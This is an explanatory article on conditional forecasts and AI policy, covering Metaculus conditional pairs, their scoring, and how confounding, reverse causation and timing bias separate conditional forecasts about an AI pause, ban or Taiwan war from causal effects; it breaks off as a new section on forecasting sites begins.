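# Conditional forecasts and conditional trees for AI policy and shock scenarios

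## What a conditional forecast is and why AI forecasters use it

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2035 if governments impose a pause on AI development, or if China invades Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. AGI is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though the exact definition varies by forecasting question.

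The more familiar kind of forecast is a single probability or date. Someone who gives AGI a 48% chance of arriving by 2035 is averaging its chances across many possible futures, weighting each future by how likely they think it is. In some, AI companies build as fast as they can. In others, a treaty slows them down, a legislature bans the largest training runs, a war cuts off the supply of chips, or chips run short for ordinary commercial reasons. A reader who sees only the 48% cannot tell how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is in any one of these futures.

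People often need the separate conditional forecasts. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) described an essay proposing a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A government weighing that proposal wants one forecast with the deal and another without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, argues more generally that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. It recommends building forecasts around conditional questions instead.

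### How the parts add up to the headline

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. War over Taiwan breaks out in 10 of them, and AGI arrives by 2035 in 3 of those 10. Among the 90 futures without a war, AGI arrives by 2035 in 45. The conditional probability of AGI given war is then 3 in 10, or 30%, and given no war it is 45 in 90, or 50%. In general, the probability of an outcome A given a condition B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

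P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

AGI arrives by 2035 in 3 + 45 = 48 of the 100 futures, which is where the headline of 48% comes from. The law of total probability expresses the same sum as an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each condition:

P(AGI) = P(AGI | war) × P(war) + P(AGI | no war) × P(no war)

= 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.48

In this example, war lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 by 20 points, but it lowers the headline forecast by only 2 points because the forecaster gives war a 10% chance. Even a war that made AGI by 2035 impossible would lower the headline only to 45%. In the original example, a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5% would publish 50% whether or not they considered war.

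A reader who knows only the 48% headline forecast for AGI by 2035 and the 10% chance of war can't work out the forecast for a world at war, because any value from 0% to 100% would fit. The forecast without war would be about 53% if war ruled out AGI by 2035, and about 42% if war guaranteed it, perhaps through a crash military programme. Anyone who wants the wartime forecast therefore has to ask for it separately.

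Changes in the headline forecast are also hard to interpret. If the chance of war rises from 10% to 40% and the forecaster's other views don't change, the headline forecast falls from 48% to 42%. A reader could easily mistake that drop for a loss of confidence in the technology.

The law extends to any list of possibilities that do not overlap and together cover everything. Pauses, bans, wars and chip shortages do overlap, since a war over Taiwan would probably cause a chip shortage. Four yes-or-no shocks have 16 combinations, and most forecasters don't have the patience to forecast them all. Question writers usually pick one condition and leave the rest open, so a forecast conditional on war averages over wars with a pause and wars without one.

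The law can also be used to check forecasts for consistency. If a forecaster states the chance of war, both conditional forecasts and the headline forecast, the first three numbers determine what the headline should be. Whatever the chance of war, the headline must lie between the two conditional forecasts, so a forecaster who answers 30% with war, 50% without and 55% overall has made a mistake. Passing the check shows only that the numbers are consistent with one another, and they could still be badly wrong.

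### The conditional pair and its scoring

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and build up a track record, introduced a question format for conditional forecasts in February 2023 (Metaculus, 2023). The format, called a conditional pair, consists of two forecasts of the same outcome, one assuming that a condition happens and one assuming that it does not. Metaculus calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In its launch example, the condition was that Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the outcome was that the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. Users put the probability of Alphabet falling below that value at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not.

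Metaculus points out that two people can agree about Bing's prospects and about Alphabet's but have very different views of how one bears on the other. In the war and AGI example, a second forecaster might accept both the 10% chance of war and the overall 48% forecast for AGI, but expect a war to set off a military race to build AGI, and so answer 75% with war and 45% without. Weighted by the chance of war, those figures also average to 48%, so the disagreement shows up only in the conditional forecasts.

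At first the format allowed only yes-or-no outcomes. Metaculus later extended it to dates and quantities. The condition is still a yes-or-no event, but the forecaster now gives a probability distribution for each branch. This suits AGI forecasts, since people more often ask when AGI will arrive than whether it will arrive by a fixed year.

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to decide what happened, using criteria that the question's author wrote in advance. Forecasters call this decision a resolution. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand them differently are in effect forecasting different events. Its administrators can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. They use Ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain, and Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.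 Nobody receives a score on a question resolved as Ambiguous or Annulled.

A conditional forecast assumes a condition that may not come about. Metaculus takes forecasts for the world with the condition and for the world without it. Once it is clear which world came about, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the other and resolves the remaining question like any ordinary one. A betting market would refund the bets that Metaculus would annul as forecasts.

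The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that no war breaks out and AGI arrives by 2035. The forecaster's 50% for the world without war scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The 30% for the world at war is not scored, so writing 3% or 97% instead would have made no difference.

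So forecasts about unlikely shocks can rarely be tested. If ten pairs of forecasts each have a condition with a 10% chance, one condition will occur on average, and the site will annul the other nine forecasts about a world with the shock. A single pair also can't test the difference between its two forecasts, because only one branch happens. Even after the war and AGI questions have both resolved, the claim that war would have cut the chance of AGI by 20 points remains a judgement.

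### Headline forecasts that are half of a pair

Many headline AGI forecasts are already conditional, though the condition is easy to miss. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from 1,714 respondents was a 50% chance by 2047. But respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That condition excludes a war large enough to shut down research. It is less clear whether it also excludes a government-imposed pause, and respondents may have interpreted the condition differently.

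Forecasters who expect AGI soon tend to exclude a slowdown more directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its August 2026 forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gave median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians were January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead, all "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". By November the group had moved its dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three days later,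 *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions".

Both of the November posts also call for a pause or a marked slowdown. This is consistent with their forecasts, since people who argue for a pause naturally want to describe the world without one. But each of these dates covers only the branch without a slowdown. An overall forecast also requires the probability of a slowdown and a forecast for a world that has one. A reader who compares such a date with an unconditional forecast from elsewhere may think the two forecasters disagree about technology when they disagree mainly about politics.

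The RAND report has the same limitation. Sarma and colleagues list several things that could end the current boom, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. But they largely assume in their analysis that present trends in investment and scaling will continue, and they do not develop the alternative.

### Planning, policy and changing one's mind

People ask for conditional forecasts to plan for a world in which a shock has already happened, to estimate what a policy would do, or to find out which events should change their minds. A pair of forecasts that works well for one of these purposes can mislead when used for another.

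Planning is the least demanding use of a conditional forecast. Governments prepare for a Taiwan crisis even when they think it unlikely, as Sarma and colleagues note, because the consequences would be so serious. An official drafting such a plan wants to know how likely AGI is if war breaks out, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The official doesn't need to know whether the war slowed AI down or some third development caused both the war and the slowdown, because the plan has to deal with whatever accompanies the war in either case.

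A legislator deciding whether to vote for a pause needs to know how the pause itself would change the outcome. That is a causal question, and P(AGI by 2035 | pause) may be a poor answer to it, if only because governments are more likely to pause when AI is already advancing fast.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with a pair of toy decisions. Somebody who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a prediction of rain. Somebody facing a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. They write the general case as a derivative, in which X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff:

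dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. Its size depends on Y (an umbrella is worth more in a downpour), so estimating it requires predicting Y. ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so this factor is zero and prediction is enough. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends entirely on whether it brings rain.

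A contingency plan for a war over Taiwan is meant almost entirely to prepare for the war, not to change whether it happens. A pause in AGI research is mainly meant to change what happens, because its supporters want it to alter when or how AGI arrives. The decision to pause still depends partly on a forecast of when AGI would arrive without one, because that affects how much would be lost by halting research.

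Forecasting organisations do not always keep these purposes apart. Metaculus advises users that a good conditional pair may link two events because one causes the other or because a single factor drives both. It also describes conditional pairs as a step towards understanding the impact of policy decisions, but a pair linked by a common factor cannot measure impact. The RAND recommendation has a similar gap, because whether an action would shift a probability is a causal question, which a conditional forecast does not necessarily answer.

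An event can give forecasters reason to change their minds about an outcome without causing that outcome. A falling barometer does not cause storms, but a sailor should still take notice of it. Molly (2025) describes the procedure in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*. An expert starts with a rough 10% for some distant event U. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event O and forecasts U twice, once assuming O happens and once assuming it does not. Combining these estimates with the law of total probability gives 13% for U. (A 20% chance of O, with U at 45% if O happens and 5% if it does not, would produce that figure.) The 10% and the 13% are inconsistent, but Molly considers the mismatch useful because it shows that thinking about O taught the expert something about U.

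The most useful events to condition on are uncertain ones whose outcome would change the forecast a good deal. Conditional trees link several such events to one distant outcome. Sarma and colleagues suggest two candidates for AI: systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They argue that either should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. Finding good candidates takes skill, which machines can perhaps learn. At a forecasting event in 2023, Molly reports, participants rated intermediate questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they found questions from a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3.5 more informative than those from people in the room, though the trial was very small.

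Knowledge about conditional forecasts of AI comes from several kinds of work. The theory of probability and causation establishes what the difference between the two forecasts in a pair can measure. Public platforms supply the pairs. Metaculus, for example, ran a tournament of them, the *Conditional Cup*, from October 2023 to December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which developed the conditional tree, has used structured interviews to learn how experts connect near-term events with long-run risks. Survey researchers ask larger groups to forecast under an assumed scenario or policy, and modellers multiply long chains of probabilities or simulate the delay that a shock would cause. Tests of accuracy compare conditional forecasts with what later happened, but they can use only the forecasts that were not annulled.

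## What the gap between two conditional forecasts measures

A forecaster can be certain that any pause on AI development would slow AGI down and still put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% if governments impose a pause and 43% if they do not. The two forecasts compare futures that contain a pause with futures that don't, which can differ in many ways besides the pause. The higher probability with a pause therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster expects a pause to speed AGI up.

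### A pause that seems to bring AGI closer

The forecaster in this example thinks AI progress is fast with probability 40% and slow with probability 60%. Fast progress would alarm governments and make them more willing to act, so the forecaster expects a pause in 30% of the fast worlds and only 5% of the slow ones. In a fast world, AGI arrives by 2035 with probability 90% without a pause and 60% with one. In a slow world, the figures are 20% and 10%. So a pause lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 in both kinds of world.

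Spread over 1,000 equally likely futures, these beliefs come out as follows:

| Kind of future | Number of futures | Number with AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, pause | 120 | 72 |
| Fast progress, no pause | 280 | 252 |
| Slow progress, pause | 30 | 3 |
| Slow progress, no pause | 570 | 114 |

AGI arrives in 75 of the 150 futures in which governments pause (50%) and in 366 of the other 850 (43%).

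The pause futures come out ahead because progress is fast in 80% of them (120 of 150) but in only 33% of the futures without a pause (280 of 850). The speed of progress is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the condition and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other.

To find the effect of a pause, the forecaster has to imagine imposing one in all 1,000 futures, whatever their governments would have chosen. AGI would then arrive in 60% of the 400 fast futures and 10% of the 600 slow ones, or 300 in all (30%). If something prevented every pause, AGI would arrive in 90% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones, or 480 in all (48%). Imposing a pause therefore cuts the chance of AGI by 2035 from 48% to 30%, even though the forecast conditional on a pause is 7 points higher than the forecast conditional on no pause.

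The probability of an outcome when something imposes the condition from outside is an interventional probability. Statisticians write it with the word "do", to set it apart from an ordinary conditional probability:

P(AGI | pause) = 0.60 × P(fast | pause) + 0.10 × P(slow | pause) = 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.50

P(AGI | do(pause)) = 0.60 × P(fast) + 0.10 × P(slow) = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.30

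The two lines differ only in their weights. Someone who learns that governments have chosen to pause should raise their probability of fast progress from 40% to 80%. A pause imposed from outside gives no information about the speed of progress, so the weight on fast progress stays at 40%.

It is also possible to split the 7-point gap into an effect and a remainder. Take the 150 futures in which governments pause and undo the pause. AGI would arrive in 108 of the 120 fast ones and 6 of the 30 slow ones, or 76% overall. The pause brought that down to 50%. But with no pause at all, these futures would still have been 33 points ahead of the other 850:

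50% − 43% = (50% − 76%) + (76% − 43%) = −26 + 33 = 7 points

The gap between the two forecasts combines the effect of a pause with any existing differences between the futures where a pause happens and those where it doesn't. A gap of 7 points would be consistent with a pause that does a great deal in futures that were heading quickly for AGI, or one that does nothing in futures that were slightly ahead.

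The effect of a pause is 26 points in the futures where governments would choose one and 18 points across all futures. A legislator may need a different figure if the pace of progress is already clear on the day of the vote. The relevant effect is then a 30-point drop, from 90% to 60%, if progress is fast, and 10 points if it is slow. Anyone who asks what a pause would do should therefore specify the circumstances.

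Confounding can also exaggerate an effect. Governments might find a pause easier to agree on after a financial crash has cut AI companies' funding, because AI development would already have mostly stalled. If the two pause rates in the example are swapped, so that governments pause in 5% of fast worlds and 30% of slow ones, the forecasts become 15% with a pause and 53% without. The 38-point gap is about twice the 18-point effect of imposing a pause. A reader who doesn't know which story the forecaster had in mind can't tell whether to adjust the gap upwards or downwards.

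Governments may also choose a policy because they have found out how well it will work. The blogger philh gives an example in *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (2024). An imaginary law would raise the chance of booming shoe sales from 5% by either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal probability. The president commissions a study and signs the law only if the study finds that the increase would be 5 points. The conditional forecasts are then 10% with the law and 5% without it, but imposing the law without a study would give 9% on average. The distortion could be larger for a pause. If governments sign one only after finding a way to verify it, P(AGI | pause) describes well-enforced pauses and is a poor guide to a hasty one that companies could evade.

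### When AI progress brings about the condition

The outcome can also cause the condition. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight imagines a market on whether carbon dioxide emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law. Even if the treaty had no effect, rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding it. Emissions would then be more likely to rise with the treaty than without it, and a careless reader would conclude that the treaty caused the increase.

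AI could provoke a war in the same way. A government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still can. Suppose AGI arrives by 2035 in 500 of 1,000 futures and sets off a war in 100 of those 500. War breaks out for other reasons in 50 of the 500 futures without AGI. Even though none of these wars affects AI progress, the forecast for AGI by 2035 is 67% given war (100 of 150) and 47% given no war (400 of 850).

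A forecaster who expected war to speed up AGI by setting off a crash military programme might give exactly the same numbers. Readers can't tell from the two forecasts which belief the forecaster holds, though the beliefs have opposite implications for a government that wants to avoid a war.

If the race towards AGI starts the war before AGI arrives, the race is, strictly speaking, a confounder, because it makes both the war and early AGI more likely. A question can exclude wars that follow AGI by requiring the war to come first, but that doesn't remove this confounding.

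Hidden intentions can act as confounders too. In 2022 a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and Dynomight calculated that the market implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. Dynomight thought the difference was probably due to the risk of direct clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But declaring a no-fly zone would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might escalate in other ways. An invasion of Taiwan would similarly reveal something about China's leaders, perhaps including how they would run the country's AI programme.

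### Why "war before AGI" selects late AGI

Requiring the war to come first creates its own problem. In a question that begins "if war breaks out over Taiwan before AGI arrives", the period in which a war would count lasts until AGI arrives, whether that takes five years or 25.

Suppose AGI will arrive in either 5 or 25 years, with equal probability, and the chance of war is 2% a year. War and AI have no effect on each other. War comes first in about 48 of every 500 futures with early AGI and about 198 of every 500 with late AGI. AGI therefore arrives early in only 20% of the futures in which war comes first, compared with 60% of the rest. A forecaster who reasons correctly will expect AGI in 21 years on average if war comes first and in 13 years if it does not. The two forecasts differ by eight years even though war does not delay AGI.

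Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. Suppose researchers compare heart patients who received a transplant with patients on the same waiting list who didn't. Everyone in the transplant group must have survived until a donor heart became available, while anyone who died waiting counts as untreated. The transplant group will therefore live longer on average even if the operation is useless. The waiting period is called "immortal" because nobody in the transplant group could have died during it. In the war question, the arrival of AGI corresponds to death, and a future counts in the war group only if AGI hasn't arrived before the war starts.

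Unlike confounding, this distortion doesn't require any link between war and AI. It would also appear if somebody tossed a coin every New Year's Day until AGI arrived, and the condition were that the coin landed on its edge at least once.

Epidemiologists often deal with this problem by choosing a fixed date, leaving out everyone who has died by then, and sorting the survivors by whether they have had the treatment. A question writer can do the same by making the condition "war begins within two years and AGI has not arrived by the end of that period" and comparing it with futures that reach the same date with neither war nor AGI. In the example, 4% of the early futures and 4% of the late ones have a war in the first two years, so the eight-year gap disappears.

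Yes-or-no outcomes with a deadline need the same care. In the forecast "AGI by 2035, if a pause begins before AGI", a pause has hardly any time to begin if AGI arrives in 2028, but plenty if it arrives in 2040. The condition therefore favors futures with later AGI, which makes pauses look more effective than they are, while alarming progress makes them look less effective. The two distortions could cancel out, but a forecaster has no reason to expect that.

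### The dispute over decision markets

People who want to use betting markets to make decisions have argued about these problems for years. In a decision market, traders bet on an outcome under each available option, and the market cancels the bets on the options the decision-maker doesn't choose. The economist Robin Hanson described the idea in 1999 and later proposed futarchy, a form of government in which citizens vote on goals and markets pick the policies most likely to reach them. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides Hanson wrote in 2002, gives the example of an adviser who compares the price of a bet on war if the United States moves its troops with the price if it doesn't. The slides also list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

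A blogger writing as Anders_H stated the objection in general form in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. The post imagines an American election in which voters want to know whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would be more likely to cause a nuclear attack by North Korea. There are seven equally likely states of the world. North Korea's leader stays in power in four of them. Clinton wins two of those and Bush wins two, and each candidate's pair includes one attack. Rebels overthrow the leader in the other three, of which Clinton wins one and Bush wins two, and no attack follows. The winner doesn't affect whether an attack happens in any state, so the interventional probability of an attack is 2/7 for both candidates. But the conditional probability is 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, so a country that followed the market would elect Bush even though doing so wouldn't reduce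 the risk.

In 2022, Dynomight generalised the point, arguing that conditional markets share the weaknesses of observational studies in medicine, where people who take a vitamin differ in many ways from people who don't. Even a perfectly accurate market would supply only conditional probabilities. Dynomight also described a problem with markets whose prices determine the decision. Suppose an official will act only if the price ends above 25%. The price is 30%, and a trader thinks the true figure is 20%. If the trader is right, the price will probably fall below 25% and the market will cancel the bet, so the trader has little reason to make it. Sceptical traders therefore stay away, and the price remains too high.

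Dynomight restated the argument in 2025 with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price at the close and refunds bets on the other. A day before the close, the organiser reveals which kind of trick coin B is. If it always lands heads, its price rises and anybody who bought it early wins a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price falls, coin A is flipped instead, and they get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth almost a dollar, even though B is slightly less likely to land heads than A. A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, set up this market, and traders pushed the price of coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing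 debate* in the site's newsletter.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that the price of coin B is badly biased and says that nobody should base a decision on it. But he attributes the bias to somebody making the decision using information that came out after the market set its price. Market designers can avoid this by letting people with inside knowledge trade and by announcing the moment of decision just before it comes. Dynomight had also devised a version in which the decision falls on a randomly chosen day. For that version, Hanson would run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

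Hanson's earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests how often the bias would mislead. In its example, speculators don't know what a company will be worth if it dismisses or keeps its chief executive, but the board knows both values exactly and picks the better option. Each price then averages only over the cases in which the board chooses that option, so the wrong option can have the higher price. Hanson picked the numbers to produce a worst case and reports that the ranking rarely flips under other assumptions. This is somewhat reassuring for a board that needs only a ranking, but someone weighing a pause against its downsides also needs the size of the effect, which can be badly wrong even when the ranking is right.

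The Manifold newsletter partly sides with Hanson. It compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that nobody treats as a refutation of democracy. The coin example requires exactly known odds, a scheduled revelation and a market that decides everything by itself, and real policies seldom combine all three. This is a fair reply to the coin example but not to the pause example, which needs none of those features, only an ordinary government reacting to ordinary news.

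Another reply, *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, denies that the flaw is inherent in futarchy. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.) A decision-maker can announce that the market will cancel every bet 99.9% of the time, and that the other 0.1% of the time the bets will stand and the policy will be chosen at random. Traders make money only in the random cases, so they have to estimate what the policy would cause. The post also argues that real markets already work a little like this, because people and institutions sometimes act unpredictably and traders have to price that in.

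Much of this dispute doesn't apply when the forecast doesn't decide the policy. No government has promised to pause AI if forecasts on a website favor it. A forecaster who thinks a pair of conditional forecasts about a pause is too high can lower them without cancelling the question, so there is no equivalent of the 25% threshold or the trick coin.

Hanson's cures don't apply here either. The officials who would decide on a pause don't take part in the forecasting, and they haven't announced a date for the decision. Any decision will depend on years of AI news that comes out after today's forecast, and Hanson expects a bias when such information arrives between the price and the decision. The two camps disagree about whether a well-built decision market can escape confounding, but the arguments of both imply that the gap between two public forecasts about a pause may be far from the pause's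 effect.

The claim about unpredictable institutions also applies here. Whether a pause passes could depend on a by-election or a minister's illness, and the more such accidents matter, the closer the gap between the two forecasts comes to the pause's true effect. But chance has to play a large part in the decision before the two are close. Suppose that half the time governments respond to the speed of progress as in the original example, and half the time they decide for unrelated reasons, with a 15% chance of a pause whether progress is fast or slow. The forecasts would then be 40% with a pause and 46% without. The gap now has the right sign, but before rounding it is a drop of between 5 and 6 points, less than a third of the true 18.

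### Random decisions and near-random ones

Choosing the policy at random is the only remedy that always removes confounding, because the state of AI can't influence a random draw. Dynomight proposes a version that randomizes only one decision in 20 on average. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the market's prices as a guide. On 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides the policy.

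Randomising a pause decision in this way would mean a 1 in 40 chance of halting AI development worldwide when no government wanted to, and a 1 in 40 chance of not halting it however urgent a halt seemed. No legislature would agree to that, and Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomise its no-fly zones. As a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* points out, the scheme also yields causal estimates only for the actions of people who opt in. A forecaster can't enrol anyone else, and the Chinese leadership won't randomise its decisions about Taiwan.

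Random choice also costs money. If bets stand only one time in a thousand, traders need stakes about a thousand times larger to make their research worthwhile. The post proposes that sponsors buy insurance. A sponsor who would have spent $10,000 to attract traders would instead promise $10 million with a 0.1% chance of having to pay it, and an insurer could cover that promise for about $10,010. Commenters replied that traders would still tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere.

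In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a system would otherwise have adopted, because dropping a planned change is usually less disruptive than making an unplanned one. This improves the estimate for the world without the policy but leaves the estimate for the world with the policy exposed to selection bias. For an AI pause, the estimate with the policy is the more uncertain of the two.

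Close votes can serve as a substitute for random assignment. Hanson has proposed election markets that count only if the result is nearly even, when luck largely decides the winner. Forecasters could likewise be asked what would happen if a national parliament passed an AI pause treaty by one or two votes, and what would happen if it rejected the treaty by the same margin. The two scenarios would then be nearly alike apart from the result of the vote. But these forecasts could rarely be scored, because few votes are that close. A narrow result can also change what follows. A pause that barely passes may last only until the next election, so its effect is a poor guide to that of a popular one.

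### How exogenous are a pause, a ban, an invasion and an earthquake?

Forecasters can also choose exogenous conditions, which are events whose causes lie outside AI progress. The occurrence of such an event is not evidence of how fast AI was advancing, so the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal, provided the question also deals with the timing problem.

A major earthquake in Taiwan comes closest to being exogenous. The state of AI doesn't affect when faults slip, so a forecaster who learns of the earthquake has no reason to revise their view of how fast AI was moving the day before. The condition is close to perfectly exogenous if it is worded as "an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more". It is less so if worded as "an earthquake that halts most production of advanced chips for six months", because whether that happens depends on how many factories are elsewhere and how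 much stock the industry holds, and an AI boom would affect both.

An invasion of Taiwan ranks second, some way behind. Many of its likely causes, such as Chinese domestic politics, Taiwanese elections and the military balance, have little to do with AI. But Beijing might also attack because it is losing the AI race, or hold back because its own companies need Taiwanese chips. Hostility between the United States and China would be another confounder, since it makes war more likely, restricts the chip trade and raises military spending on AI. It is hard to say how large these links are. A forecaster who thinks they are small can treat the gap as a rough estimate of an invasion's effect, but with less confidence than for an earthquake.

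A ban comes third, slightly ahead of a pause in last place. A ban here is a permanent law, such as a prohibition on the largest training runs. Legislatures take a long time to pass one, and some of the pressure for it may come from worries about jobs, electricity prices or children, which don't track the pace of research closely. A pause is a temporary halt that governments could call at short notice, and its supporters mostly want it as a response to dangerous progress. That makes a pause the most sensitive of the four to the pace of research, which confounds the forecast, although a ban prompted by a frightening demonstration would be just as confounded.

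The events that yield the cleanest estimates, such as earthquakes, are the ones no policymaker controls. An earthquake destroys factories, as an invasion might, but it doesn't bring sanctions, mobilisation or a military race to build AGI. A question about an earthquake can therefore isolate the effect of a sudden chip shortage, which is only one part of what a war would involve. It is even less informative about a pause, during which companies would keep their chips and governments would restrict how they use them.

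### Dates, controls and direct questions

An easy way to avoid both reverse causation and the timing problem is to give the condition a short window. For example, a question might ask for the probability of AGI by 2035 given a pause in the next six months. AGI is very unlikely to arrive before that window closes, so neither problem arises. Confounders remain, as Dynomight illustrates with a company that has a bad chief executive and a new owner. According to rumour, the owner hates the executive and would wreck the company out of spite. If the executive is dismissed within a month, the rumour is probably true, and the share price two years later will probably be lower, even though the dismissal itself helped the company.

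A short window can even make confounding worse. A pause within six months would be so surprising that a forecaster would have to assume governments had seen something alarming that wasn't public. A pause that soon is also so unlikely that the site would almost certainly annul the question conditional on it.

In *Mantic Monday* in January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed using dates differently, by having forecasters predict today what a pair of conditional forecasts will be on the eve of the decision, when the confounder is already public. In his example, Democratic policies would add 3 percentage points more to economic growth than Republican ones. There is also a 25% chance that the country strikes oil before the election, which would raise growth and make a Republican victory more likely. An ordinary pair of forecasts shows a Democratic advantage of only about 1.4 points. Predictions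 of the eve-of-election pair show 6.25% growth under the Democrats and 3.25% under the Republicans, which recovers the full 3 points.

The method also works on the pause example. On the eve of the decision, everybody can see whether progress is fast, so the forecasts will be 60% with a pause and 90% without in a fast world, and 10% and 20% in a slow one. Weighting the fast world at 40% and the slow one at 60% gives the correct averages of 30% with a pause and 48% without. But a pause decision, unlike an election, has no fixed date. If governments hold a vote only when progress is fast, there will be no eve-of-decision forecasts in slow worlds, and the average will cover only fast ones. The method also fails to remove the effect of information that officials have and forecasters don't, as Alexander acknowledges of private information in the election case. It also requires four markets instead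 of two.

A question writer can instead hold the state of AI fixed in the wording. For example, one pair of questions could assume that on 1 January 2028 the best systems can complete a month-long software project unaided, and ask for the probability of AGI by 2035 with and without a pause starting that month. A second pair would assume that they cannot. If the speed of progress is the only confounder, the difference between the two forecasts in each pair is the true effect of a pause in that case. The overall effect is the average of the two differences, weighted by the probability of each case. This is the standard statistical method of controlling for a variable, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* sets out the same calculation for its North Korean example.

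That post nevertheless calls the method impractical, because each further confounder doubles the number of forecasts. Speed of progress, international tension and public alarm already require 16 forecasts, even with only two values each. Forecasters may also disagree about which confounders matter, or change their minds while the question is open. Two values are also crude, because some worlds in which AI can finish a month-long project are far closer to AGI than others, and governments will be more inclined to pause in the closer ones.

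The wording must also describe AI as it is before the pause, not after it. Suppose a question assumed a pause in 2028 and fixed the abilities of AI systems in 2030. Most of the pause's effect would come from holding those abilities back, so a forecaster who took them as given would find little effect left. Dynomight describes the general requirement as controlling for everything upstream of both events and nothing downstream, and thinks it is hard to meet and sometimes impossible.

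The last option is to ask for the effect directly. A researcher can tell forecasters to suppose that something unrelated to AI progress imposed a pause next January, and ask how much that would change the chance of AGI by 2035. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the forecasting company FutureSearch's automated forecaster, distinguishes conditional questions from interventional ones. The company's conditional tool covers events outside the user's control. For choices the user controls, a separate tool forecasts the outcome of each option under stated assumptions about an intervention. Simulations of the delay from a shock are also interventional, because the researchers impose the shock themselves.

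Direct questions take little effort to ask and address exactly what a legislator wants to know, but nobody can score the answers. Forecasters have to imagine a pause that happens for no reason. If governments do pause in 2028, they will have had reasons, so the imagined pause will still not have happened. It may also be unclear what to imagine. A pause that no government wanted would have no inspectors and no public support, and companies might ignore it. One forecaster might picture that while another pictures a pause that everyone obeys, and their answers would differ even if they agreed about AI.

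For a pause, it therefore makes sense to ask forecasters for the effect directly, and also for the chance of fast AI progress and for forecasts with and without a pause at each speed of progress. In the example, someone who claims an effect of 18 points should also give a 40% chance of fast progress, forecasts of 60% with a pause and 90% without one if progress is fast, and forecasts of 10% and 20% if it is slow. Only the 40% and one of the four conditional forecasts can later be checked against what happens, but a forecaster whose direct answer doesn't follow from the other numbers will at least know there is a mistake.

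## Paired questions on forecasting sites and markets, and why few people trade them

A legislator who wanted forecasts of AGI with and without a pause might look first at public forecasting sites, where anyone can set up such a question in a few minutes. On Metaculus, a user builds a conditional pair from two existing questions, and moderators review it. Forecasters stake no money, so they lose only the time they spent if a forecast is annulled.

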